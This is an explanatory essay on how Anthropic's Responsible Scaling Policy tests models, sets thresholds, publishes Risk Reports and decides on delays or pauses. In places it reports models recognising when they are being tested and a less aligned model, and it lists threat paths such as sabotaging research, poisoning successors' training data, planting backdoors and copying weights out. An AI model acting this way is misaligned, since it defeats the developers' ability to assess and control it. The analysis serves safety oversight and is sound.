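Anthropic always compares the new model with the last one it tested fully, which may not be the last one it released. Otherwise a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a full test. Suppose each of three updates multiplies effective compute by 1.6. The first update reaches 1.6 times the level of the last fully tested model and the second reaches about 2.6 times, so neither needs full testing. The third needs full testing because it reaches about 4.1 times that level.

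A model that is notably more capable gets a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic has to show, in a four-part argument, that the model is unlikely to reach any relevant threshold even with improvements a moderately well-funded group could make, barring surprising advances in technique.

Anthropic starts with threat models, which describe who might cause a catastrophe, how they might do it, and which missing ability currently stops them. It has to make a compelling case that it has found the most likely and most serious threats, and that no threat it has left untested poses a substantial risk.

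The developer then runs tests, which must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. The testers also have to explain the results and check that they reflect the model's abilities, because a low score may only mean that a tool was broken or the instructions were unclear.

The third part is elicitation. The testers use versions of the model without safety training, because the refusals it produces could hide capabilities that attackers might reach by jailbreaking or stealing the model. They also have to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

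Finally, Anthropic forecasts how much the scores are likely to rise before the next full round of tests. These forecasts are informal but necessary, because people will be using the model for months after testing ends. Anthropic also leaves a safety margin in case someone modifies the model through one of its fine-tuning products, or steals the model and improves it. It described the effects of such changes as very difficult to estimate.

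Anthropic aimed to finish the whole process, including the decision, within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Staff write up the evidence in a Capability Report, where they argue that the model is far enough below the threshold and recommend what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If they choose to deploy the model, they first share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer can also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections are ready.

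If Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it acts as though the model has. It raises its protections to ASL-3 and, at the same time, runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that ASL-3 is enough. The follow-up works like the comprehensive assessment, but tests for the next thresholds up. For example, if Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached CBRN-3 (significant help for people with basic technical training), it would then have to show that the model was far from CBRN-4 (substantial help for a state weapons program).

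### Why a stronger model is harder to clear

Under this procedure, Anthropic has to show that a model is far from being dangerous, and it adds protections if it can't. It never has to prove that the model is dangerous. Testers can show that a model is far from CBRN-3 by finding just one step that an attacker can't avoid and that the model is bad at. Proving that it has crossed CBRN-3 would take something close to a demonstration that novices get much further toward a working weapon with its help. A multiple-choice test might be enough to clear a very weak model, and in 2023 Anthropic planned to run some thorough tests only on models that did well on simple tests like that.

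As models improve, they pass more of the simple tests. A pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since answering questions about viruses is much easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. But once a model passes a test, Anthropic can no longer use that test as evidence that the model is safe, so it has to find a harder one that the model fails. Harder tests take longer to build and run, and many of them need people.

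Eventually the developer may run out of tests that the model fails, although nobody has shown that the model can do any harm. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warns of a possibly long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it can't rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, so it adds the protections anyway. The tests can also mislead in other ways, for instance if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

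In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold (automating an entry-level researcher's job), but said that ruling it out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

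Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic set warning-sign tests in advance, and a model stayed at ASL-2 until it triggered one, even if there was doubt about its capabilities. Version 2.0 replaced these tests with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

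The newer rule is safer in doubtful cases because it defaults to more protection, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the test results can see whether a model passed half of a published list of tasks, which was the 2023 policy's threshold for autonomy, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a case is "compelling".

### The stricter numbers of 2023

Version 1.0 also had tighter numbers. Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a 6× safety buffer and set the elicitation allowance at 1% of the training cost.

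A safety buffer is the margin between the level at which a test flags a model and the level at which the model would be dangerous. Anthropic wanted one because developers can easily overshoot. They train models in discrete sizes, half-trained models are awkward to test, and serious tests take time. With a 6× buffer, the test flags a model when it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

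The 6× buffer had to be larger than the 4× testing interval. Suppose a model just misses the alarm level in one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold and it has passed the alarm level. It is still a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the danger level, so training can safely continue within that margin while the testers finish their work. If the buffer had been only 3×, the model could have become dangerous before anyone tested it again. Anthropic thought higher safety levels might need larger buffers or a test after every doubling of effective compute.

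In October 2024, version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval and changed or dropped the other numbers. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months because, according to its changelog, the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It replaced the 1% rule with a statement that elicitation should match the effort it expected from real adversaries. It also replaced the 6× buffer with a promise of informal forecasts, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

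There is a good case for dropping the 1% rule, because a terrorist group's budget doesn't grow when Anthropic spends more on training. One percent is $1 million for a $100 million training run and $10 million for a $1 billion run. The longer interval is also defensible if the alternative is a rushed test that misses something.

Losing the buffer matters more. Testing at fourfold intervals is safe only if warning signs appear more than one interval before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic may well be right that nobody could measure that margin, but without measuring it, nobody could know whether the remaining interval was short enough.

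### What went wrong in the first year

Anthropic reported four shortfalls alongside version 2.0. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy with tests it considered better but had not updated the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations lacked the basic elicitation techniques described earlier, best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6× buffer, so it relied on empirical observations and rough predictions.

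Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it was following them.

That seems right for the missed deadline. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows by about 2% in three days. The testers also used the time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic responded to missing the three-month deadline by extending it to six months, which is a little awkward, but its stated reason, to avoid hurried and poor elicitation, is sensible.

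The problems with elicitation and the buffer are more serious because they affect whether a low score can be trusted. A buffer is supposed to leave room for errors such as weak elicitation, so the two problems make each other worse. Anthropic argued that the missing buffer mattered little at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

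### Testing by compute or by the calendar

The length of a testing interval depends on how fast models are improving. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes 12 × ln *k* ÷ ln *g* months to grow by a factor of *k*. The table applies this formula to the two rates in Anthropic's example, ninefold growth a year for normal progress and 81-fold for double the normal rate. The figures are illustrative, since Anthropic chose these rates to explain a definition, not to report measurements.

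| | 9× growth a year | 81× growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until effective compute grows 4× (testing interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time until it grows 6× (2023 safety buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth in three months | 1.7× | 3× |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× |

A testing interval set in effective compute gets shorter when progress speeds up, but one set in months doesn't. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a six-month rule is stricter than the compute rule, because it only allows a tripling between tests. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it increases ninefold in six months, which exceeds the whole 6× buffer. A developer that tested only every six months could then go from a model below the warning level to one well past the danger level. The old three-month rule would have kept growth within the buffer, since effective compute would only have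 tripled between tests.

Version 2.2 required a new round of full testing after a set period or a set increase in effective compute, whichever came first. The compute condition would come first only if effective compute grew more than 16-fold a year. It would therefore have mattered most in the situation that worries Anthropic most, when AI systems are speeding up AI research. That situation may be close, since Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, relying on its expectations of future models.

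Fast progress also leaves less time to do the testing. After a fourfold increase, a model with a 6× buffer has room to grow by another factor of 1.5. That takes about 2.2 months at the normal rate and 1.1 months at double the rate. Anthropic's target for finishing a comprehensive assessment was about a month, so at double the rate the testers would use up almost all of the margin. (The buffer comes from version 1.0 and the one-month target from later versions, so no single policy contained both.)

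Compute alone would be a poor guide because it leaves out improvements made to a model after training. Anthropic informally estimated that these had contributed a factor of three a year. Including them at the normal rate gives 9 × 3 = 27-fold growth a year, so a fourfold improvement takes about five months instead of 7.6. The total improvement in six months is about 5.2×, which is more than the 4× interval but less than the old 6× buffer, so six months is a tolerable rule of thumb at the normal rate.

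### Risk Reports since 2026

Version 3.0 dropped both conditions in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. The report covers all of the company's publicly available models, and similar models can share an analysis.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's reports must also cover a model used only inside the company if it could pose risks from sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. They must always cover models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

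For each model, Anthropic has to present evidence of what the model can do and how it behaves, and describe the protections and how well they work. For each threat, it has to estimate the risk that remains after those protections and discuss whether the model has crossed the threshold. It then gives an overall level of risk and, if it thinks the benefits justify that risk, explains why. If this explanation relies partly on the risk that rival models pose anyway, Anthropic also has to analyze the competition.

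A Capability Report covered much less. It mainly addressed whether a model was far enough from a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report covered the protections.

Anthropic must also report where its practice departed from what it had described, which goals it missed, and whether its decisions to use models internally between reports still look reasonable. In the August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But GovAI points out that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

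Models can improve a great deal between reports, so Anthropic also promises separate analyses of individual models. It publishes one when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is in this category. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

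"Significantly more capable" has replaced "notably more capable", but Anthropic hasn't defined it numerically. The August report shows that it can be difficult to judge. Anthropic described an internal model, called only Model 2, as "somewhat more capable" than Claude Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz compares two of the measurements in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills.

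The lack of a numerical threshold for new tests matters more if progress speeds up. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would grow threefold between reports three months apart and ninefold between reports six months apart. It would also grow by more than 40% in the 30 days that can pass between a report's coverage date and its publication. The old 4× rule would have required new tests during the six-month gap. Now, testing during that gap depends on whether Anthropic judges a model to be significantly more capable, and on whether it is willing to test more often than the policy requires.

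The standard of argument has also become more flexible. Version 2.2 listed the same four parts for every comprehensive assessment. In version 3.4, as with the sabotage argument described earlier, a developer can start with a simple argument and needs a stronger one as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This saves effort on obviously incapable models, but the developer has to notice when the simple argument no longer works.

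### A strong model and a weaker one

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, has a little over 100 pages. The August report has 186 and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic worked out its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about the other two threats.

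For that argument, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. One is already known. Another is unknown, severe and pervasive, meaning that it would affect a model's behavior in a broad range of situations. The last is unknown and severe but appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is the product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that protections fail to prevent

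Anthropic adds up the three results and argues that the total is very low. It mostly describes the factors in words, such as "low" and "very unlikely", and each of these judgments needs its own supporting argument. It also considers eight ways a model could do lasting damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors, planting backdoors in code, or copying itself out of the company. It rates the risk as "low" instead of "very low" to allow for its own uncertainty.

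Mowshowitz accepts the formula, which is true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure its factors. He also objects to the list of eight dangers. Anthropic knew what was on the list when it designed its defenses, so its success against those dangers may be weak evidence of how well it would handle one it hasn't thought of.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report as expressing less confidence about Model 2 despite all this work, because tests based on set tasks no longer registered the improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that models scored too close to the maximum on most of the autonomy tests behind the February report for the tests to tell them apart.

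Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released on June 30, 2026, got much less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers the Responsible Scaling Policy in 18 pages. Because the model didn't advance the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess chemical and biological risks, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

Three of these five tests concerned known biological weapons: long tasks in acquiring and designing a virus, virology questions with images, and designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. The other two concerned novel weapons. In one, the model had to design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 leading specialists in machine learning for biology. In the other, it had to predict whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell would package properly. Anthropic tested several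 snapshots from training and a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test.

For automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5, which it had already concluded was below the threshold. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison. Anthropic released that model in July and judged it to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This approach saves a lot of work and is logical, provided that the judgment about the stronger model was correct. Any error in that judgment carries over to every weaker model that Anthropic clears in this way.

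Anthropic said it was difficult to tell with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 had crossed the threshold for known biological weapons. It applied the corresponding protections anyway, as it had for earlier models. This saved effort because once the protections are in place, the exact answer matters less, and Anthropic may describe the evidence in less detail. A developer can avoid having to settle whether a model needs protections by applying them, as long as the protections exist and work.

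Neither shortcut works for assessing a model's motives, because a less capable model can still behave worse. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 was also much more likely than earlier models to say that it might be in a test. Anthropic gave it a full alignment assessment, which takes up about 30 pages, considerably more than the section on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

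A new frontier model gets much more attention. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, made what Anthropic called a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. On the same day, Anthropic published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which analyzes in nearly 60 pages the danger that the model might act harmfully on its own.

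*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card, written by outside experts, agrees with Anthropic that this later model was probably below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But it says the same depth of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models, especially as capabilities accelerate and testers have less time before each release. It encourages Anthropic to develop new tests for that threshold with outside groups, and to run more tests that need people.

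## When must a model be held back?

When tests show that a model is over a threshold, or fail to rule that out, the developer may have to hold the model back. It can withhold the model from the public, stop its own staff from using it, or put off training anything more capable. It can also refuse to keep the weights without stronger security, which may mean deleting them.

What a developer should hold back depends on the danger. METR's bioweapons example showed that weak defenses against misuse are a reason not to deploy a model, while weak security is a reason not to build another. If a model might sabotage its developer's research, the developer may have to restrict it before any release.

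Anthropic's policies have treated these decisions quite differently:

| Decision | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Not until deployment measures are ready | Not until the deployment standard, or an equivalent, is in place | Executives weigh risks and benefits |
| Internal use | Same rule | Same rule, with access controls and monitoring in place of intensive red-teaming | Executives weigh risks and benefits |
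| Keeping the weights | Lock them down, and perhaps delete them | Delete them if nothing else makes them secure | No specific rule |
| Training a more capable model | Not until containment measures are ready | Not until the security standard is met | Executives weigh risks and benefits |

Version 3.4 also requires delay in two situations that depend on Anthropic's competitors.

### The promise to pause

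In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes this as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic hoped the rule would direct commercial pressure toward safety work. During a pause, it could use the strongest models it had already cleared to help with that work.

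If a model triggered a warning-sign test during training and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write better tests, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

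If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and convene a group, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to decide whether to delete the weights.

The rules were less strict for a model that customers were already using. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated what such a model could do, it would stop adding customers and check existing uses for emergencies. Because of the 6× safety buffer, it expected it would rarely have to withdraw a model. That expectation became harder to justify once Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024.

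Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. Version 2.2 of the policy still included a promise to rehearse pausing but no longer mentioned finances.

### The rule in version 2.2

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy or store a model if either of two conditions held:

- The model was far enough from the existing capability thresholds for ASL-2 protection to be appropriate.
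- The model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had implemented the required ASL-3 safeguards and confirmed that the model was far enough from the next set of thresholds.

The word "store" means that Anthropic should not even keep a model that met neither condition. Anthropic had several options before deleting such a model. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures, which could be quicker or simpler than the full standard but had to provide the same assurance. It might block some of the model's answers, send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, it might move them to an isolated network used for nothing else. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least.

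If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold until the original met the deployment standard. If the problem was security, Anthropic would delete the model's weights. It expected to need these steps rarely.

Anthropic also promised not to train any other model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. During training, it would compare new models with that one and pause training of any that matched or exceeded its capabilities. Once Anthropic met the security standard, it could train such models even if the defenses against misuse were unfinished.

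As with the capability tests, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They also approved interim measures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust were again told before Anthropic went ahead, but had no vote. The board's formal power was to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

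This rule was fairly strict, but it left a lot of discretion in judging what counted as "the same level of assurance", and the two people who made that judgment also had a product to release. Still, they could not approve a release on the grounds that the model would do more good than harm. Anthropic had weighed risks and benefits when it wrote the standards, and after that the only question was whether a model met them.

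### Escape clauses

Every early version of the idea had some provision for a developer whose rivals pressed ahead. The one METR suggested in 2023 set demanding conditions for continuing to scale. The developer would have to exhaust its other options, keep working with governments on immediate limits for everyone, including itself, and still test its models rigorously. It would also have to acknowledge "immediate (not future hypothetical) catastrophic risks from AI systems, including their own". A company would find it embarrassing to invoke such a clause, and this was probably part of its purpose.

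The clause in version 1.0 was narrower and would not have covered an ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

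By version 2.2 the clause had become much broader, though it appeared only in a footnote. It applied if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had wanted a requirement to try everything else first, but the clause did not include one. Nor did it require Anthropic to consult any government beforehand.

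The footnote relies on marginal risk, the risk a developer's model adds on top of the models that others have released or will soon release. Suppose one unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by five percentage points. A second might add only half a point, because most people who want help with an attack can already get it. The second developer can truthfully call its contribution small, even though the two models together raise the chance by 5.5 points.

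The words "on track to imminently pass" create a further problem, because two developers could approach a threshold together, each expecting the other to skip the safeguards. Each could then lower its own safeguards in response, making both predictions true. The footnote was attached to the provision on policy changes, so Anthropic's board would presumably have had to approve any such step, but a board knows no more about a rival's plans than its executives do.

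### What replaced the rule in 2026

Version 3.0 removed the two conditions for deploying or storing a model, because Anthropic no longer wanted to promise to pause when its rivals might not. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead weighs risks and benefits in its Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result.

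Each decision now weighs a model's benefits against its risks, which the old rule did not require. This is sensible in principle, since a model that might speed up vaccine research is worth some risk. But such benefits are hard to measure, and a company with a finished model can usually think of some.

The board and the trust also learn of decisions later than they did under version 2.2, which required Anthropic to share a decision to deploy before acting on it. They now receive the Risk Report and the decision promptly after the executives approve it.

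The board and the trust gained power in one respect, because both must now explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Under version 2.2, neither had a vote on individual decisions. Besides analyzing the competition, Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements preserve some of what METR wanted from an escape clause, since Anthropic has to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

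Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major" role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report where the question would come up. If they conclude the absolute risk is low, they don't need the argument about rivals or the extra votes. An outside reviewer might disagree, but by then the model could already be in use.

### When competitors' conduct requires a delay

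Appendix A of version 3.4 contains the remaining commitments to delay. They apply in three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
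| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

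The table omits the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it is neither safely in the lead nor competing only with careful rivals. One careless company is enough to rule out the second scenario, which requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. This is deliberate, because Anthropic doesn't want careless rivals to take the lead.

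Under version 2.2, a model that Anthropic couldn't clear counted as dangerous, so missing evidence led to more protection. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, so missing evidence leaves it free to proceed. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information.

Both scenarios that require delay also depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research; crossing a weapons threshold is not enough. It is uncertain whether Anthropic has such a model. Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, but that determination was about future models. Zinner notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section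 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. The scenarios could therefore apply now or very soon, depending on Anthropic's rivals.

The first scenario probably won't apply often. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic hasn't defined "soon", but with gaps that short it would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model.

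Anthropic can always choose to wait. The original Appendix A in version 3.0 didn't mention this, so readers could have taken its scenarios as a complete list. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may hold back models in other circumstances and would strongly consider pausing to make them safer. It has used this discretion to delay training its next model and, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, to pause the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

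Anthropic is developing some new restrictions outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Lotz reports that it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Unlike the risk-benefit decision, this restricts one kind of internal use for a fixed time. Anthropic also plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

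### One model under three versions

An invented case makes the differences clearer. Suppose Anthropic has just trained a model that crosses the current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has ASL-3 protections, but its classifiers don't cover the new kinds of request, and extending them will take two months. Building security that can stop state hackers will take a year. A rival is three months behind.

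Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can't release the model now or put it to ordinary internal use. The model would probably fail even the expert red-teaming required at ASL-3.

After two months, the next step depends on whether the model belongs at ASL-4, a level whose definition Anthropic had only guessed at. One guess was that an ASL-4 model could cause millions of deaths if deployed without safeguards, and a weapon comparable to COVID-19 would fit that description. If the model is at ASL-4, Anthropic must lock down the weights, consider deleting them, and stop training until it has defined ASL-4 and put the containment measures in place. That would probably take at least the year. If the model is only at ASL-3, Anthropic can keep training and can release it once it passes the red-teaming.

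If the policy requires Anthropic to hold a model back, Anthropic must do so even if it loses its lead to a rival, unless the rival is so reckless that the situation counts as an extreme emergency. Anthropic has to use judgment in classifying the model and deciding whether to delete it.

Under version 2.2, the nearest threshold is CBRN-4. This model probably crosses it, since both thresholds concern what a team of recent PhDs could achieve with the model. Anthropic had promised to describe the safeguards for such a model before training or deploying one, but in this example the model already exists and the safeguards have not been described.

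The model therefore meets neither the condition for deployment nor the one for storage. The next step would be interim measures, which Anthropic wrote for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Applying them here would mean matching the assurance of an ASL-4 standard that doesn't exist, so the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to interpret the policy. They might decide that sending all biology questions to a weaker model was enough to prevent misuse, but that would not stop a state from stealing the weights. Keeping the model on an isolated network might prevent theft, although it would probably make the model hard to offer to customers. On a strict reading of the policy, Anthropic should delete the weights if neither approach works, and train no model as capable until its security improves.

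If the rival is going to cross the threshold without equivalent safeguards, and if three months counts as "imminently", Anthropic could use the footnote to lower its own requirements. If the rival has good safeguards, Anthropic can't use the footnote and must wait.

**Version 3.4** has a threshold for exactly this danger but doesn't require Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's plan to extend its ASL-3 protections suggests that it would wait two months for the classifiers, although the plan doesn't state that they must be ready before release. Anthropic would not have to wait a year for the security, which appears only in its recommendations for the industry.

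Appendix A doesn't require a delay either. Crossing a weapons threshold doesn't make the model "highly capable", so the first two scenarios wouldn't apply even if the rival were three years behind. If the rival has a better protection that Anthropic could copy with few resources, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it can release the model in the meantime.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would therefore weigh the risks against the benefits. If their main reason for going ahead is that the rival will soon offer the same capability, they are arguing from marginal risk, so the board and the trust would have to approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic instead releases the model between two reports, it would publish a separate analysis, and the policy doesn't specify whether the board and the trust must approve that analysis.

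Staff might be using the model during this time. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to report on an internal model that posed significant extra risks at any of the policy's thresholds, including those for weapons. Version 3.4 limits this duty to risks from sabotage and automated research. If the model's only new risks involved weapons, Anthropic could use it internally without publishing anything about it.

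Anthropic could still choose to wait the full year. Its policy would also allow it to release the model after two months, a month before its rival catches up, even though a state could steal the weights.

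## How much should a developer plan before acting at each level of stakes?

Planning takes time, and plans for systems that nobody has built are often wrong. A developer that releases a model early and fixes what goes wrong will usually learn faster than one that tries to foresee everything. But a developer can't fix every mistake afterwards, because withdrawing a product won't recover a stolen model or undo an epidemic.

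RSPs require more planning when the stakes are higher. If little can go wrong, the developer acts and learns from the results. If a serious mistake is possible but unlikely, it tests heavily before it acts. If a catastrophe is a real possibility, it doesn't act until it has a convincing case that the model is safe. Such a case may take a long time to build. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its higher safety levels might require technical breakthroughs, because developers generally couldn't yet provide affirmative evidence that a model was safe.

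### A small model of the decision

Some simple arithmetic shows why the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. The numbers are invented and only the comparisons between them matter. Let

- B be the benefit of releasing a model,
- H the harm if the developer releases a dangerous model,
- p the chance that the model is dangerous,
- C the cost of testing it, and
- m the chance that the test misses the danger in a dangerous model.

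The developer has three options, with these expected values:

- Release the model untested: B − pH
- Test it, and release it only if it passes: (1 − p)B + pm(B − H) − C
- Withhold it: 0

In the formula for testing, the model is safe with probability 1 − p, passes the test and brings the benefit B. With probability pm, it is dangerous but passes, bringing both the benefit and the harm. If the test catches the danger, the developer withholds the model and gains nothing. The developer pays C in all three cases.

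Suppose that B is 100, C is 2 and the test misses 5% of dangerous models.

| | p | H | Release untested | Test first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 97.9 | 0 |
| New frontier model | 2% | 10,000 | −100 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Model near a threshold | 50% | 10,000 | −4,900 | −199.5 | 0 |

The minor update has an expected harm of 1, so a test that costs 2 isn't worth running. The same test is worth running on the new frontier model because it removes 95% of an expected harm of 200.

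For the model near a threshold, passing the test isn't enough to justify release. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 are safe and pass, but 25 of the 500 dangerous ones also pass. A model that passes still has a 25 in 525 chance of being dangerous, or nearly 5%. The expected harm from releasing it is about 476, against a benefit of 100. The benefit would exceed the expected harm only if the test missed fewer than about 1% of dangerous models.

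Testing beats untested release when p(1 − m)(H − B) is greater than C. It beats withholding when p is less than (B − C) ÷ (B + m(H − B)). If H is 10,000, testing is the best option when p is between about 0.02% and 16%. If the test misses half of all dangerous models, that range shrinks to between 0.04% and 1.9%. With a worse test, a developer has to withhold models it could otherwise have released.

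The real accuracy of tests is hard to estimate, but Christiano (2023), an early supporter of these policies, gave a rough figure in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He put the chance that Anthropic's original ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". If that means a miss rate just under 10%, testing would still be worth about 76 for the new frontier model, but about −450 for the model near a threshold.

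The formulas also assume that safe models always pass the test. METR worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms, but in this example false alarms do much less damage than misses. If a fifth of safe models failed the test, testing the new frontier model would still be worth 66.5.

### What safeguards change

Safeguards reduce H. If the developer released the model near a threshold untested, safeguards would have to prevent 98% of the harm to avoid an expected loss. If the developer tests the model first, preventing about 80% is enough. Testing and safeguards can therefore partly replace each other.

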